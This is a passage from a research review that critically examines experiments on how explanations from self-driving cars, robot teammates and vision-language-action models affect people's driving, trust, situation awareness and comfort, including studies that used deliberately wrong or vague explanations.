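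They conclude that the model's movements are tied to fixed coordinates, which would explain why VLAs often fail when someone moves an object slightly. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than their conclusion suggests, because they replaced the activity in the last two of the 18 layers that generate movements, at every position that codes for an action. This left the current camera images with little or no influence on the result, so the arm was almost replaying a recording. Without the copied activity, the arm went to the object's new position.

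### Activity that the features leave out

Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's internal activity, one layer at a time, with an autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The reconstructions captured between 91 and 99.9 per cent of the variation, but OpenVLA's success rate fell from 68 per cent to zero or nearly zero at three of the four layers, and to 35 per cent at the remaining one. OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement from 256 fixed values, and a small error can make it choose the wrong one. With π0.5, which outputs continuous movements, the success rate stayed above 95 per cent. For OpenVLA, a list of the autoencoder's active features can therefore omit activity that the movement depends on.

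People or other models name the features. Swann and colleagues inspected recordings by hand, while Jin and colleagues had a vision-language model describe the events. Jin and colleagues say that the meaning of individual features remains unclear, and Swann and colleagues acknowledge on their project page that a feature is not guaranteed to correspond to a single human concept. With probes, the concept is named from the start, but someone has to label the data.

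Testing the names given to features takes many runs because the robot must repeat the task after each change. Grant and colleagues needed more than 420,000 runs, nearly all simulated. Physical tests also carry some risk. Jin and colleagues limited how far they turned features up or down on a real arm because strong changes could make it move violently.

None of these experiments tested whether seeing the features would help an operator. A display reading "pre-grasp alignment" might warn the operator that the arm was about to close on the wrong cup, but only if the feature became active early enough and the operator knew what the words meant.

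## Experiments with drivers and teammates who must act

The explanations researchers have tested on people driving or working with a robot are much simpler than an internal feature named "pre-grasp alignment". Many are a few spoken words, such as "obstacle ahead". The experiments measure several outcomes that are easy to confuse, and an explanation can improve one while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse.

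Performance is how well people do a task, for example how quickly they take over from a car or finish a job with a robot. Understanding is how well they know what is going on. Researchers often measure it as situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is nearby, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. In a common test, researchers freeze a simulation at an unexpected moment and ask participants questions about it. Many studies also measure workload, usually with a questionnaire about effort and time pressure.

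Trust is usually an attitude that people report on a questionnaire. Calibrated trust means relying on the machine when it is right and not when it is wrong. A simple measure of it is

calibration = P(rely | machine right) − P(rely | machine wrong)

Suppose a driver lets the car carry on in 90 per cent of the situations it handles well and 60 per cent of those it handles badly. The difference, 30 percentage points, measures how well the driver's trust is calibrated. An explanation that raises the two figures to 98 and 90 per cent increases trust but cuts the difference to 8 points. One that lowers them to 88 and 20 per cent reduces trust but widens the difference to 68 points, and leaves the driver much safer than the first explanation would.

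### "Car is braking" and "Obstacle ahead"

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested 64 students in a driving simulator. The students steered along a 12-kilometre course for about half an hour, and the car braked by itself when an obstacle such as debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared. Just before the car braked, one group heard "Car is braking", which the researchers call a "how" message. Another heard the "why" message "Obstacle ahead", a third heard both in one sentence, and the fourth heard nothing.

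Drivers who heard only "Car is braking" ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both parts. This is a large difference, about 1.3 standard deviations. Koo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention even to the steering, which was still their job.

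The abstract also says that "Obstacle ahead" improved driving, but the message did so only in comparison with "Car is braking". Among drivers who did not hear "Car is braking", hearing "Obstacle ahead" made no difference compared with silence. The evidence for the main result is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers measured six aspects of safe driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and found an effect on only one. The published test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011. If the messages had no effect, six independent measures would produce at least one result that extreme about 6 per cent of the time.

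Giving the reason made drivers rate the car more highly on an index of adjectives such as "intelligent" and "reliable", by a little over half a standard deviation. But the researchers report that drivers felt worst with the combined message, which went with the safest driving. The printed averages conflict with that description, because higher scores are supposed to mean more positive feelings, yet the group described as least positive has the higher score. If the description is right, a carmaker that chose messages by customer satisfaction would not have picked the one that went with the safest driving.

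### Awareness without driving

*Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) tested explanations designed around the three levels of situation awareness. In the study, 340 people in the United States watched short videos of an automated car doing something unexpected. In one video, the car stops abruptly, and a few seconds later a pedestrian crosses behind a bus. The first-level message was "Running pedestrian detected". The second level added that the pedestrian intended to cross, and the third added a 90 per cent risk of hitting the pedestrian. Some people only read the messages, others also heard them, and a control group received none.

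All three levels improved people's answers about the scene. The type of message, including no message, accounted for about 25 per cent of the variation in scores, but scores did not differ significantly between the three levels. Some of the gain may come from remembering the message, since a person who had read "Running pedestrian detected" could probably say who was near the car without understanding the scene any better.

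Trust, by contrast, was significantly higher than the control group's only at the second level, and the type of message accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in trust. The second level also produced a higher workload than the first level or no message. Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that the third level added little that people hadn't already worked out. Alternatively, a warning of a 90 per cent risk may make a car seem dangerous, even if it has just stopped in time.

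*Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) compared eight ways of presenting takeover information with a version that had none, in an online study of 225 people. The information improved people's ratings but not their measured situation awareness. Perhaps more abstract messages don't give away the answers to situation awareness questions in the way that "Running pedestrian detected" does. Nobody in the study had to drive, so it can't show whether better answers would lead to better takeovers.

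### Requests from an inaccurate agent

A car at SAE Level 3 drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, put a small humanoid robot in a driving simulator to make these requests. The robot gave 15 drivers only accurate information, while one in three pieces of information it gave the other 15 was wrong. On the first drive, the robot gave its request and its reasons together. On the second, it gave the reasons only if the driver asked for more information, which nine of the 30 drivers never did.

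Drivers with the inaccurate robot took 2.45 seconds to take over after the request, compared with 1.54 seconds for the others (p = 0.037). The difference is about 0.8 standard deviations. At 130 kilometres per hour, the highest speed limit on the route, a car would travel 33 metres in the extra time. Taylor and colleagues think drivers with the inaccurate robot spent that time checking the road for themselves. The two groups' ratings of trust did not differ significantly, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the delay.

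Whether the robot gave its reasons at once or only when asked had no effect on drivers' takeover time (p = 0.91), but it may have affected how they drove afterwards. Among drivers with the inaccurate robot, the average top speed after a takeover was about 90 kilometres per hour when the robot gave its reasons at once and 85 when drivers had to ask. The researchers suggest that the fuller message made drivers more confident.

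They also conclude that giving reasons immediately can lead people to trust an unreliable system too much. When drivers had to ask for reasons, those with the inaccurate robot complied with fewer requests than those with the accurate one (p = 0.035). When drivers got the reasons immediately, compliance did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.63).

This conclusion depends on very few decisions, because drivers refused only nine of 240 requests. The published statistics fit the following pattern, with one refusal per driver:

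| When the robot gave its reasons | Drivers who refused, inaccurate robot | Drivers who refused, accurate robot |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Only if asked | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

If this is right, immediate reasons hardly changed how many people refused the inaccurate robot. Most of the change came from two drivers who had refused the accurate one. The drive with immediate reasons also always came first, so practice could have produced the same pattern. Compliance also isn't the same as calibrated trust, because a driver who takes over when the road ahead really is closed is right to comply, even if the robot gives a wrong detail about the closure. Measuring calibration would have required counting justified and unjustified requests separately.

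### Explaining after the event

A driver who has just taken control may not have time to listen to an explanation, so one option is to give it later. Körber, Prasch and Bengler tried this in a 2018 experiment that Avetisyan and colleagues discuss. Forty drivers went through three takeovers in a simulator, and half received an explanation afterwards. These drivers felt more strongly that they understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers, but they did not trust or accept the system more. After a takeover caused by roadworks, their trust fell, while the other group's trust stayed the same.

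A loss of trust can be appropriate. A driver who learns that the car can't handle roadworks has a better mental model of it and good reason to rely on it less near roadworks. But drivers in this experiment rated their own understanding, and those ratings don't show that they could predict the next request or would handle it better.

Timing also affects whether explanations raise trust. The University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?* reports that, in a simulated drive with events such as an approaching police vehicle, explanations increased trust only if they came before the car acted. *When2Talk* (2026) lists other influences on how people judge a car's explanations, including perceived risk, driving difficulty and whether the explanation is correct.

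### The time it takes to listen

Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, tested the benefit of an explanation separately from the benefit of an early warning. Twenty-three people played a number puzzle on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself towards a construction zone. Fifteen seconds before the zone, a beep signalled that they should take over. Each person experienced four versions: the beep alone, the beep followed by an explanation, a general warning 15 seconds before the beep, and an early warning that included the explanation. Afterwards they ranked the four from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) and rated the time pressure on a 20-point scale.

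| Version | Average rank | Average time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Beep alone | 3.61 | 6.57 |
| Beep, then explanation | 2.83 | 5.53 |
| Early warning, then beep | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| Early warning with explanation, then beep | 1.70 | 5.35 |

People clearly preferred an early warning, but adding an explanation to it did not significantly improve its rank (p = 0.65). The beep with an explanation also did not rank significantly better than the beep alone after correction for multiple comparisons. Adding an explanation to the early warning roughly doubled the average time pressure. Wiehr and colleagues found that time pressure differed between the four versions, but they don't report a separate test comparing the early warning with and without an explanation.

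One participant who heard the explanation after the beep said it had been clear who should take over, "but then I forgot because the explanation distracted me". This is easy to understand, because the message was long. It described a car ahead that kept changing lanes, suggested that its driver might be ill or drunk, and repeated the instruction to take over. The English version has 35 words, which would take about 14 seconds to say at 150 words a minute, and the driver had 15 seconds to take control. The researchers don't report how well people took over, so the evidence of harm comes from ratings and comments.

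An explanation can save time as well as use it, because a driver who hears "obstacle ahead" knows where to look. As a rough rule, a message is worth the time if

p · s > t

where p is the chance that it tells the driver something new, s is the number of seconds it then saves, and t is the number of seconds it takes. Suppose a message is news to the driver half the time and then saves 3 seconds of searching the road. Its expected saving is 1.5 seconds. That is enough to justify the two words "obstacle ahead" but not a 14-second account of another driver's behaviour. The rule exaggerates the cost of speech, since people can put their hands on the wheel while they listen. It is more accurate for text on a screen, because a driver can't read and watch the road at once.

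Telling drivers what to do can save very little time. Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, had 45 people watch driving videos and press a button to change lane or speed. A cue that named the coming task made them about 43 milliseconds faster than a general alert did, an effect of 0.57 standard deviations. At 80 kilometres per hour, a car travels about one metre in that time. When another task interrupted them after the cue, the advantage shrank from 50 to 37 milliseconds. The cue gave no reason for the task. Adding a reason might save more time or less, but it would have to save much more to make up for the time a whole sentence takes.

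Pictures have a similar drawback. *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving* (Zhou, Luo and Kaner, 2025) compared three displays projected in front of 18 young drivers. The drivers looked more often at a detailed picture of the surrounding traffic than at the other two (p < 0.001), which the researchers interpret as a sign of lower situation awareness. They also describe takeovers with this display as significantly slower than with one that placed its markings on the real road, but the p-value was 0.09, so the evidence for this difference is weak. The experiment varied how the display presented information, not whether it gave a reason.

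### Building a house with a robot teammate

People who work well together can often predict each other's next move. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations let people do the same with a machine. A person and a software-controlled robot had to complete a house of 89 objects as fast as possible in the building game Minecraft. The robot gathered wood and stone and made tools, but only the person could build. The robot chose its next job with a small decision tree that took account of what the person seemed to be doing.

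The researchers compared three displays. The first gave no explanation, the second showed the robot's current choice in a short phrase, such as "Chop Birch Wood", and the third showed the whole decision tree with the active branches highlighted. The person could always see the robot's view of the game. Both kinds of explanation were faithful because they came directly from the tree that controlled the robot.

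In the first experiment, 48 people watched recorded games that stopped every two minutes for questions. Neither explanation helped them perceive what was happening, presumably because they could already see it. Both helped them understand the robot's decisions, the tree more than the phrase. Only the tree helped them predict what the robot would do next (p < 0.05).

In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft built the house. Each first built it alone. Their build times fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster players experts and the other 13 novices. Everyone then built the house three more times with a robot, once with each display. They believed they were working with three different robots, but the same program controlled the robot each time.

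| Display | Watchers' understanding | Novices' building time | Experts' building time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrase | Better comprehension | Faster than with no explanation | Slower with explanations (both kinds taken together) |
| Decision tree | Better comprehension and prediction | No benefit, and slower than with the phrase | Slower with explanations (both kinds taken together) |

The display had a large effect on novices. It accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in their times, after allowing for differences between people (calculated from the published test statistic). The experts' slowdown only just reached statistical significance (p about 0.04). Paleja and colleagues published the differences as adjusted scores, not minutes, so it isn't clear how much slower the experts were.

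They suggest that experts could already guess what a cooperative robot would do, so the explanation took their attention and told them little. In terms of the rule above, p was low for the experts. It was higher for the novices, but the tree took too long to read. The display also showed some players how the robot inferred what they were doing, and experts finished faster without this information, which supports the same idea. Knowing the robot's guess might help a player correct it, but the experts seem to have had little use for it.

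The researchers split participants into novices and experts after seeing the data, and with groups of 13 and 17 people, the split could easily look different in another sample. One group of people answered questions about the tree and another built the house. A player may need to understand the tree while placing a block, which is harder than understanding it while watching a recording.

Choosing a display by the players' ratings would have led to the wrong choice. Players rated the robot with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without an explanation, and the pattern was similar for novices and experts. Among players who did not see the robot's guesses about them, the tree also increased trust. The robot behaved the same way each time, so the higher ratings did not reflect better performance by the robot, and experts were slower with explanations even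 though they rated the robot more highly.

Other studies of teamwork have also found better ratings without better results. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), people who received explanations of a software agent trusted it more (p = 0.034) and reported a much lower workload. They finished their tasks less than 4 per cent faster on average, not a significant difference (p = 0.35), and were slower in one of the four scenarios. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) reports that sharing beliefs about teammates' goals improved how people perceived the collaboration but not how well the team performed. A lower workload may still be worth having for someone who works with a robot all day.

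Explanations may help a working relationship more after a disagreement. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot that refused to help them immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot gave a reason, but recovered better over time when the robot gave one. Perhaps people had no time to consider the reason during the emergency and thought about it later. Regaining trust is useful only if the refusal was justified, since a convincing excuse from a faulty robot could also restore trust.

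### Learning before the emergency

People can also study explanations before they have to act. Kaufman, Costa and Kimani (2024), in *Effects of Multimodal Explanations for Autonomous Driving*, used a self-driving car to teach 41 ordinary drivers to drive on a race track. Each person drove, watched the car drive four laps in a realistic simulator, and then drove again. A control group watched without explanations. The others learned where the car was going, such as to the left edge of the track, and some also learned why, such as to reduce the grip needed for the next bend. One group saw the best line projected on the track instead of hearing it described.

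Kaufman and colleagues measured each driver's distance from the best line, speed and lap time, so the study tested performance as well as opinion. They conclude that the coach can teach novices and that both the content of an explanation and how the car presents it affect what people learn. They advise keeping explanations efficient, because some learners felt overloaded even though they weren't driving at the time. The study had about ten people in each group, which is too few to rank the explanations reliably.

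*Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), a dissertation that includes this study, reports that people who trusted the coach learned more. Trust may have helped them learn, but noticing their own improvement may also have led them to trust the coach. Because the car always drove competently, the result can't show how trust would affect learning from a coach that was sometimes wrong.

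Teaching in advance can also prepare a driver for failures the car doesn't detect. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) simulated such a failure at SAE Level 2. The car steered towards a collision with a motorcycle and gave no warning, so the driver had to notice the danger and intervene. An explanation attached to a takeover request can't help then, because there is no request. In Tempe, the Uber car's alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for any wording to help the operator. A display that is always on might reveal such a fault earlier, as the low cyclist score did for CW-Net's safety driver, but it requires attention for the whole journey.

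### Remote operators of robotaxis

Explanations seem likely to help remote operators. A robotaxi that can't work out how to pass some roadworks may stop and request help from a person who has not yet seen the road. The experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) said that the operator receives a notification, connects to the car and assesses the situation, then either drives the car remotely or gives it instructions until it can continue by itself.

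No published experiment appears to vary the explanation a robotaxi gives its remote operator. Recent studies have focused on the controls. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) tested a touchscreen for giving a car high-level commands, with 14 experienced operators. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared three ways of guiding cars past roadworks and varied how many cars needed help at once. In its pilot tests, handling four requests at once was already highly demanding.

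The results from drivers may not carry over to this job. If the car has stopped safely, it doesn't travel another 300 metres while the operator spends ten extra seconds reading. The delay matters more when there is a queue, because if an operator spends ten extra seconds on each of four requests, the last car waits 30 seconds longer before anyone looks at it. Like the Minecraft experts, an operator who has dealt with the same roadworks all morning may need no explanation, but one who has just started a shift may benefit from a short phrase.

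An experiment could show operators the same stopped cars with no reason for the stop, a short reason or a detailed one, and measure how long operators take and whether they send the right command. Some of the reasons should be wrong. If a car reports a parked lorry when the lorry is waiting in traffic, an operator with calibrated trust would check the camera before telling the car to drive around it.

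## Experiments with passengers, including wrong explanations

Unlike a remote operator, a passenger in a driverless car usually can't check its cameras or send it a different command. The car's explanations can still affect whether the passenger feels safe, wants to take over or books another ride. Most passenger experiments measure reactions like these, and a few have also given people wrong explanations on purpose.

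### One drive, three explanations

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people in the United States simulated drives lasting 10 to 30 seconds. The car dealt with situations such as a pedestrian jumping into the road, a driver running a red light and a flat tyre. The researchers wrote an explanation for each drive, which appeared on the dashboard while a synthetic voice read it aloud. They made three versions of every drive and changed only the explanation:

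- Accurate: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- Wrong reason: "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- Wrong action and wrong reason: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

Each person watched nine of the 27 drives in all three versions. After each video, people rated from 0 to 10 their comfort in relying on the car, their satisfaction with the explanation and their confidence in the car's driving ability. They also said whether they would rather rely on the car or take control. The researchers later dropped three drives because the car made mistakes in them, such as speeding.

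| Average result | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rather rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All the differences between versions were statistically significant (p < 0.001). Even with accurate explanations, people would have taken control nearly two-thirds of the time.

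The table doesn't support Kaufman and colleagues' advice that designers get the action right before the reason. A wrong reason alone lowered confidence in the driving by 1.48 points, and adding a wrong action lowered it by another 0.84. Perhaps the first error of any kind lowers confidence the most. The study can't show which error is worse because it had no version with a wrong action and a correct reason, a combination the researchers considered implausible.

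The researchers also found that confidence was 0.45 points lower when the wrong action would have caused a crash if the car had carried it out than when it would not have. The comparison is between different drives, so some of the gap may come from traffic that people found more worrying anyway.

Although two-thirds of the explanations contained errors, people's general trust in self-driving cars was about the same after the experiment as before. But they agreed less than before that they understood why such cars make decisions (p < 0.001).

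### When a wrong explanation is evidence about the driving

The fall in confidence surprised the researchers, since the driving was identical in all three versions. But the question was about the car's driving ability, and a clip of 10 to 30 seconds is weak evidence of that, so it was reasonable to consider the explanations too. A driving examiner would also worry about a learner who braked correctly for a pedestrian but said they had braked for a cyclist.

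Whether the worry is justified depends on how the car produces its explanations. In terms of odds,

odds(faulty | wrong) = odds(faulty) × P(wrong | faulty) / P(wrong | sound)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a passenger thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the car's perception is faulty, or odds of 1 to 19. If the explanation comes straight from the list of objects that the planner uses, it might be wrong 40 per cent of the time when perception is faulty and 2 per cent of the time when it is sound. Hearing one wrong explanation then multiplies the odds by 20 and raises the chance of a fault to about 51 per cent. If a separate program writes captions from the camera images and is wrong 20 per cent of the time whether or not perception is faulty, a wrong explanation doesn't change the odds, and it would be a mistake to think less of the driving because of it.

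Driving models that write out their reasons fall between these cases, because they produce the text and the trajectory from the same images, but the two don't always match. Participants didn't know which kind of car they were watching, so neither a large nor a small drop in their confidence was clearly a mistake.

*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) tested explanations from LLaVA, a general vision-language model that answered questions about five scenes from recorded drives. LLaVA had no part in the driving, so its wrong answers revealed nothing about how the car drove. Twenty people judged whether the answers were correct. LLaVA did fairly well on ordinary questions but accepted false premises, for example when asked about a right turn while the car was going straight. Participants marked the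 answers to such questions as wrong in 97 of 100 judgements and were unsure about the other three. Seventeen of the 20 said that incorrect answers would affect how safe they felt.

In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, confidence in the driving was 2.3 points higher with accurate explanations than with the worst ones. A company could therefore raise confidence in a bad driving system by making its explanations more accurate. The study didn't include a car that gave no explanations, so it can't show whether good explanations raise confidence, wrong ones lower it, or both. For the same reason, it doesn't test the researchers' suggestion that companies should perhaps offer no explanations if they can't be sure the explanations are accurate.

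In these experiments, a "wrong" explanation is one that doesn't match the street. It can still be faithful to the car's decision. If a car mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist and brakes, "a cyclist is crossing the road" is wrong but faithful, because it gives the car's actual reason for braking. A caption that correctly named the pedestrian would please the passenger but hide the fault. Passengers can notice an error about something visible, but they can't tell when a believable reason played no part in the decision.

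### Vague explanations that hide errors

Broader wording can also prevent visible errors in an explanation. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023) compared vague and specific spoken explanations. Thirty-nine people in virtual-reality headsets rode in a simulated car they couldn't control. On the vague ride, the explanations used "traffic sign" for every traffic light, "road user" for every pedestrian and "vehicle" for everything else that moved. A passenger might hear that the car was stopping because of the traffic sign, but not that the light was red. On the specific ride, the explanations named the red light, the van or the cyclist. One of the 22 specific explanations wrongly described a car as a van.

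*A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) added results from a third ride, on which 12 of 24 specific explanations were wrong. For example, one described a pedestrian as a cyclist, and another described a green traffic light as switched off. The errors never affected the driving. People rated each ride from 1 to 7 and pressed a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

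| Average result | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Felt like taking over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Passengers were significantly more anxious on the ride with many errors than on either of the other two. One wrong explanation in 22 seemed to do no harm. Specific explanations with few errors were about as reassuring as vague ones, although the 2024 abstract suggests the vague ones made passengers feel less safe.

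The evidence that specific explanations make people want to take over is weaker. The 2023 paper reports a significant difference between the vague ride and the mostly accurate one (p = 0.037). Omeiza and colleagues suggest this is because people who understood the car's reasoning could disagree with it. But the two papers seem to describe the same three-ride experiment. Their averages for these two rides are identical, and the 2023 paper gives average ranks above 2, which is impossible if each person ranked only two rides. In the analysis of all three rides, the only significant difference in the wish to take over is between the vague ride and the one with many errors. The printed p-value is 0.017, but the published ranks imply that this is the value before correction for multiple comparisons, which would raise it to about 0.05.

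Passengers also took a different route through the simulated town for each kind of explanation. They complained of aggressive manoeuvres once on the ride with vague explanations and five times on the ride with many errors, so the route may have contributed to the difference in anxiety. The errors were probably still the main cause, since 25 of the 39 passengers described the explanations on that ride as implausible.

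### The incentive to stay vague

These results mean that a company with an unreliable perception system could make passengers more comfortable by calling both pedestrians and cyclists "road users", instead of spending years teaching the system to distinguish them. One passenger on the vague ride wrote that "it feels like the vehicle has a better understanding of the surroundings" when the explanations are more general, although the car's perception had not improved.

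A score for the accuracy of explanations would reward the same choice. A pedestrian and a cyclist are both road users, so

P("road user" is correct) ≥ P("cyclist" is correct)

In an invented example, a car identifies the exact type of road user 50 per cent of the time but recognises that something is a road user 99 per cent of the time. If its explanations say only "road user" instead of naming the type, their accuracy rises from 50 to 99 per cent, though the car's perception has not improved. "Slowed as a precaution" would score even better. Wrong reasons did so much harm in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues that designers have another motive to choose vague wording. For example, "Braking, someone is crossing the road" would have been correct whether the person was walking or cycling.

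This incentive may be weak for a company whose perception system works well, since one error in 22 had no visible negative effect. It is strongest for companies whose systems give passengers the most reason to worry.

Specific explanations can reveal classification errors, which aren't always harmless. In Tempe, a display that called Elaine Herzberg a "road user" throughout would have hidden the changes of classification that contributed to her death. Passengers can also report faults they notice. NHTSA's investigation of phantom braking relied heavily on complaints from drivers, and someone who keeps hearing "cyclist" when there are only pedestrians could make a similar complaint. However, details take time to hear, and passengers may not need to know whether the vehicle ahead is a van or a car. Omeiza and colleagues deliberately chose errors that made no difference to the driving, and some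 of their passengers found the specific explanations repetitive.

A car could give passengers short, general explanations and still store the specific classifications for engineers and investigators. Omeiza and colleagues recommend that regulators consider standards for perception accuracy and require clear interfaces for passengers. The accuracy standards would do more to remove the incentive, if regulators tested the stored classifications rather than the spoken explanations.

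### Explanations before the car acts

*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) compared early and late explanations by putting 32 people in a driving simulator set up as a Level 4 car. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected events on each. On one drive, the car gave no explanations. On another, it explained its actions 7 seconds in advance, for example with "Emergency vehicle approaching. Stopping." On a third, it explained them within a second afterward. On the fourth, it described what it wanted to do and asked for permission.

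Trust ratings were higher with early explanations than with none (p = 0.013), late ones (p = 0.018) or requests for permission (p = 0.04). People also preferred the car with early explanations to the silent one. Taken together, early and late explanations didn't increase trust significantly compared with silence (p = 0.48). Anxiety and mental workload didn't differ significantly between the drives. People considered the car that asked for permission less intelligent than the one that gave early explanations (p = 0.041).

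The events may account for some of the difference, because Du and colleagues list different ones for each kind of drive. The drive with late explanations included a truck that had stopped abruptly, while the one with early explanations had an oversized vehicle, heavy traffic and a police car. A sudden obstacle could lower trust regardless of when the explanation came.

Seven seconds is also longer than many real situations allow. Uber's software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and Alpamayo-R1 plans only about 6 seconds ahead. A car can announce a new route or an approaching ambulance early, but it can't announce 7 seconds in advance that it will brake for a child who has just run into the road. But *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020), an online survey, found that people want explanations most in emergencies. All 20 people in the study by Atakishiyev and colleagues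 said they would rather hear an explanation before the car acts, but the questionnaire didn't ask what the car should do when there is no time to explain first.

For less urgent news, a delayed explanation can be better than an immediate one. In *When2Talk*, published in September 2026, 41 people sat in the passenger seat of a virtual-reality car and watched the road or used a phone. On some rides, a voice announced all six events as they happened. On others, it announced an approaching emergency vehicle at once, waited 20 seconds to report a later arrival time or a blocked drop-off point, and left out the other three events. People rated the selective voice as much less interrupting (2.14 compared with 3.71 on a 7-point scale) and somewhat more appropriate. They considered the timing of the two delayed messages more appropriate than when the voice gave them immediately, and the messages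 about as useful.

When the car stopped for a pedestrian, passengers gave silence an average usefulness rating of 2.39, compared with 4.71 for a spoken explanation. One passenger said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". Average trust was almost the same with both voices (4.95 and 4.96), but people who had trusted self-driving cars more at the start were much more favourable to the selective voice. A car that stays silent to avoid interruptions may therefore best suit passengers who need little reassurance.

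People rated the emergency vehicle announcement as significantly more interrupting with the selective voice than with the other voice (2.46 compared with 1.90), even though its wording and timing were the same. It may have stood out more because the selective voice spoke less often. The difference could also be chance, which is a reason for caution about other differences of half a point.

### Who wrote the explanation?

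None of these studies tests whether a faithful explanation is more useful to a passenger than a merely plausible one. Kaufman and colleagues wrote their explanations themselves, and *When2Talk* used recorded messages. Omeiza and colleagues used a program that predicted the car's action from the scene with decision trees and turned the important branches into a sentence. If the prediction was wrong, the program used fixed rules and the simulator's data instead. The researchers then edited the sentences and inserted errors. Even the original sentences came from a surrogate model, so they didn't necessarily give the car's reasons.

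The results therefore show how people react to certain words at certain times. This is useful for designing a voice or display, but a passenger can become more comfortable without understanding the car any better. Omeiza and colleagues didn't include a ride without explanations, partly because earlier research had found that even placebo explanations, which contain no useful information, have positive effects. The passenger studies mostly ask how people feel and don't test whether they can predict what the car will do.

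A better test would use a car with a planted fault, such as braking for overhead signs. One group of passengers would receive explanations from a method that had passed faithfulness tests, and another would receive believable captions written from the video. Both groups might feel equally safe, but only the first should get better at predicting when the car would brake again.

Testing on real roads makes passengers' reactions more realistic but can make the explanation even less connected to the driving. *What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) used real vehicles and mixed reality, which adds computer graphics to a person's view of the road. It compared displays of the car's perception, its attention or both, shown either all the time or only in risky situations. Showing what the car perceived improved passengers' ratings of trust, safety, usability and awareness of the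 situation without adding to their mental effort, even though this display gave no reasons for the car's actions. The researchers also suggest using estimated traffic risk to decide when to show explanations, especially if passengers feel overwhelmed. *TimelyTale*, a later project by Kim, Hwang and colleagues, builds a dataset for assessing when passengers want explanations.

Atakishiyev and colleagues describe the 2023 road test as using a "wizard" experimenter. In such studies, named after *The Wizard of Oz*, a hidden person plays the part of the automation, usually by driving the car. This lets researchers study passengers in real traffic without relying on an experimental planner to keep them safe. But if a person was driving, a display of what the software perceived couldn't show why the car braked, because the driver made that decision.
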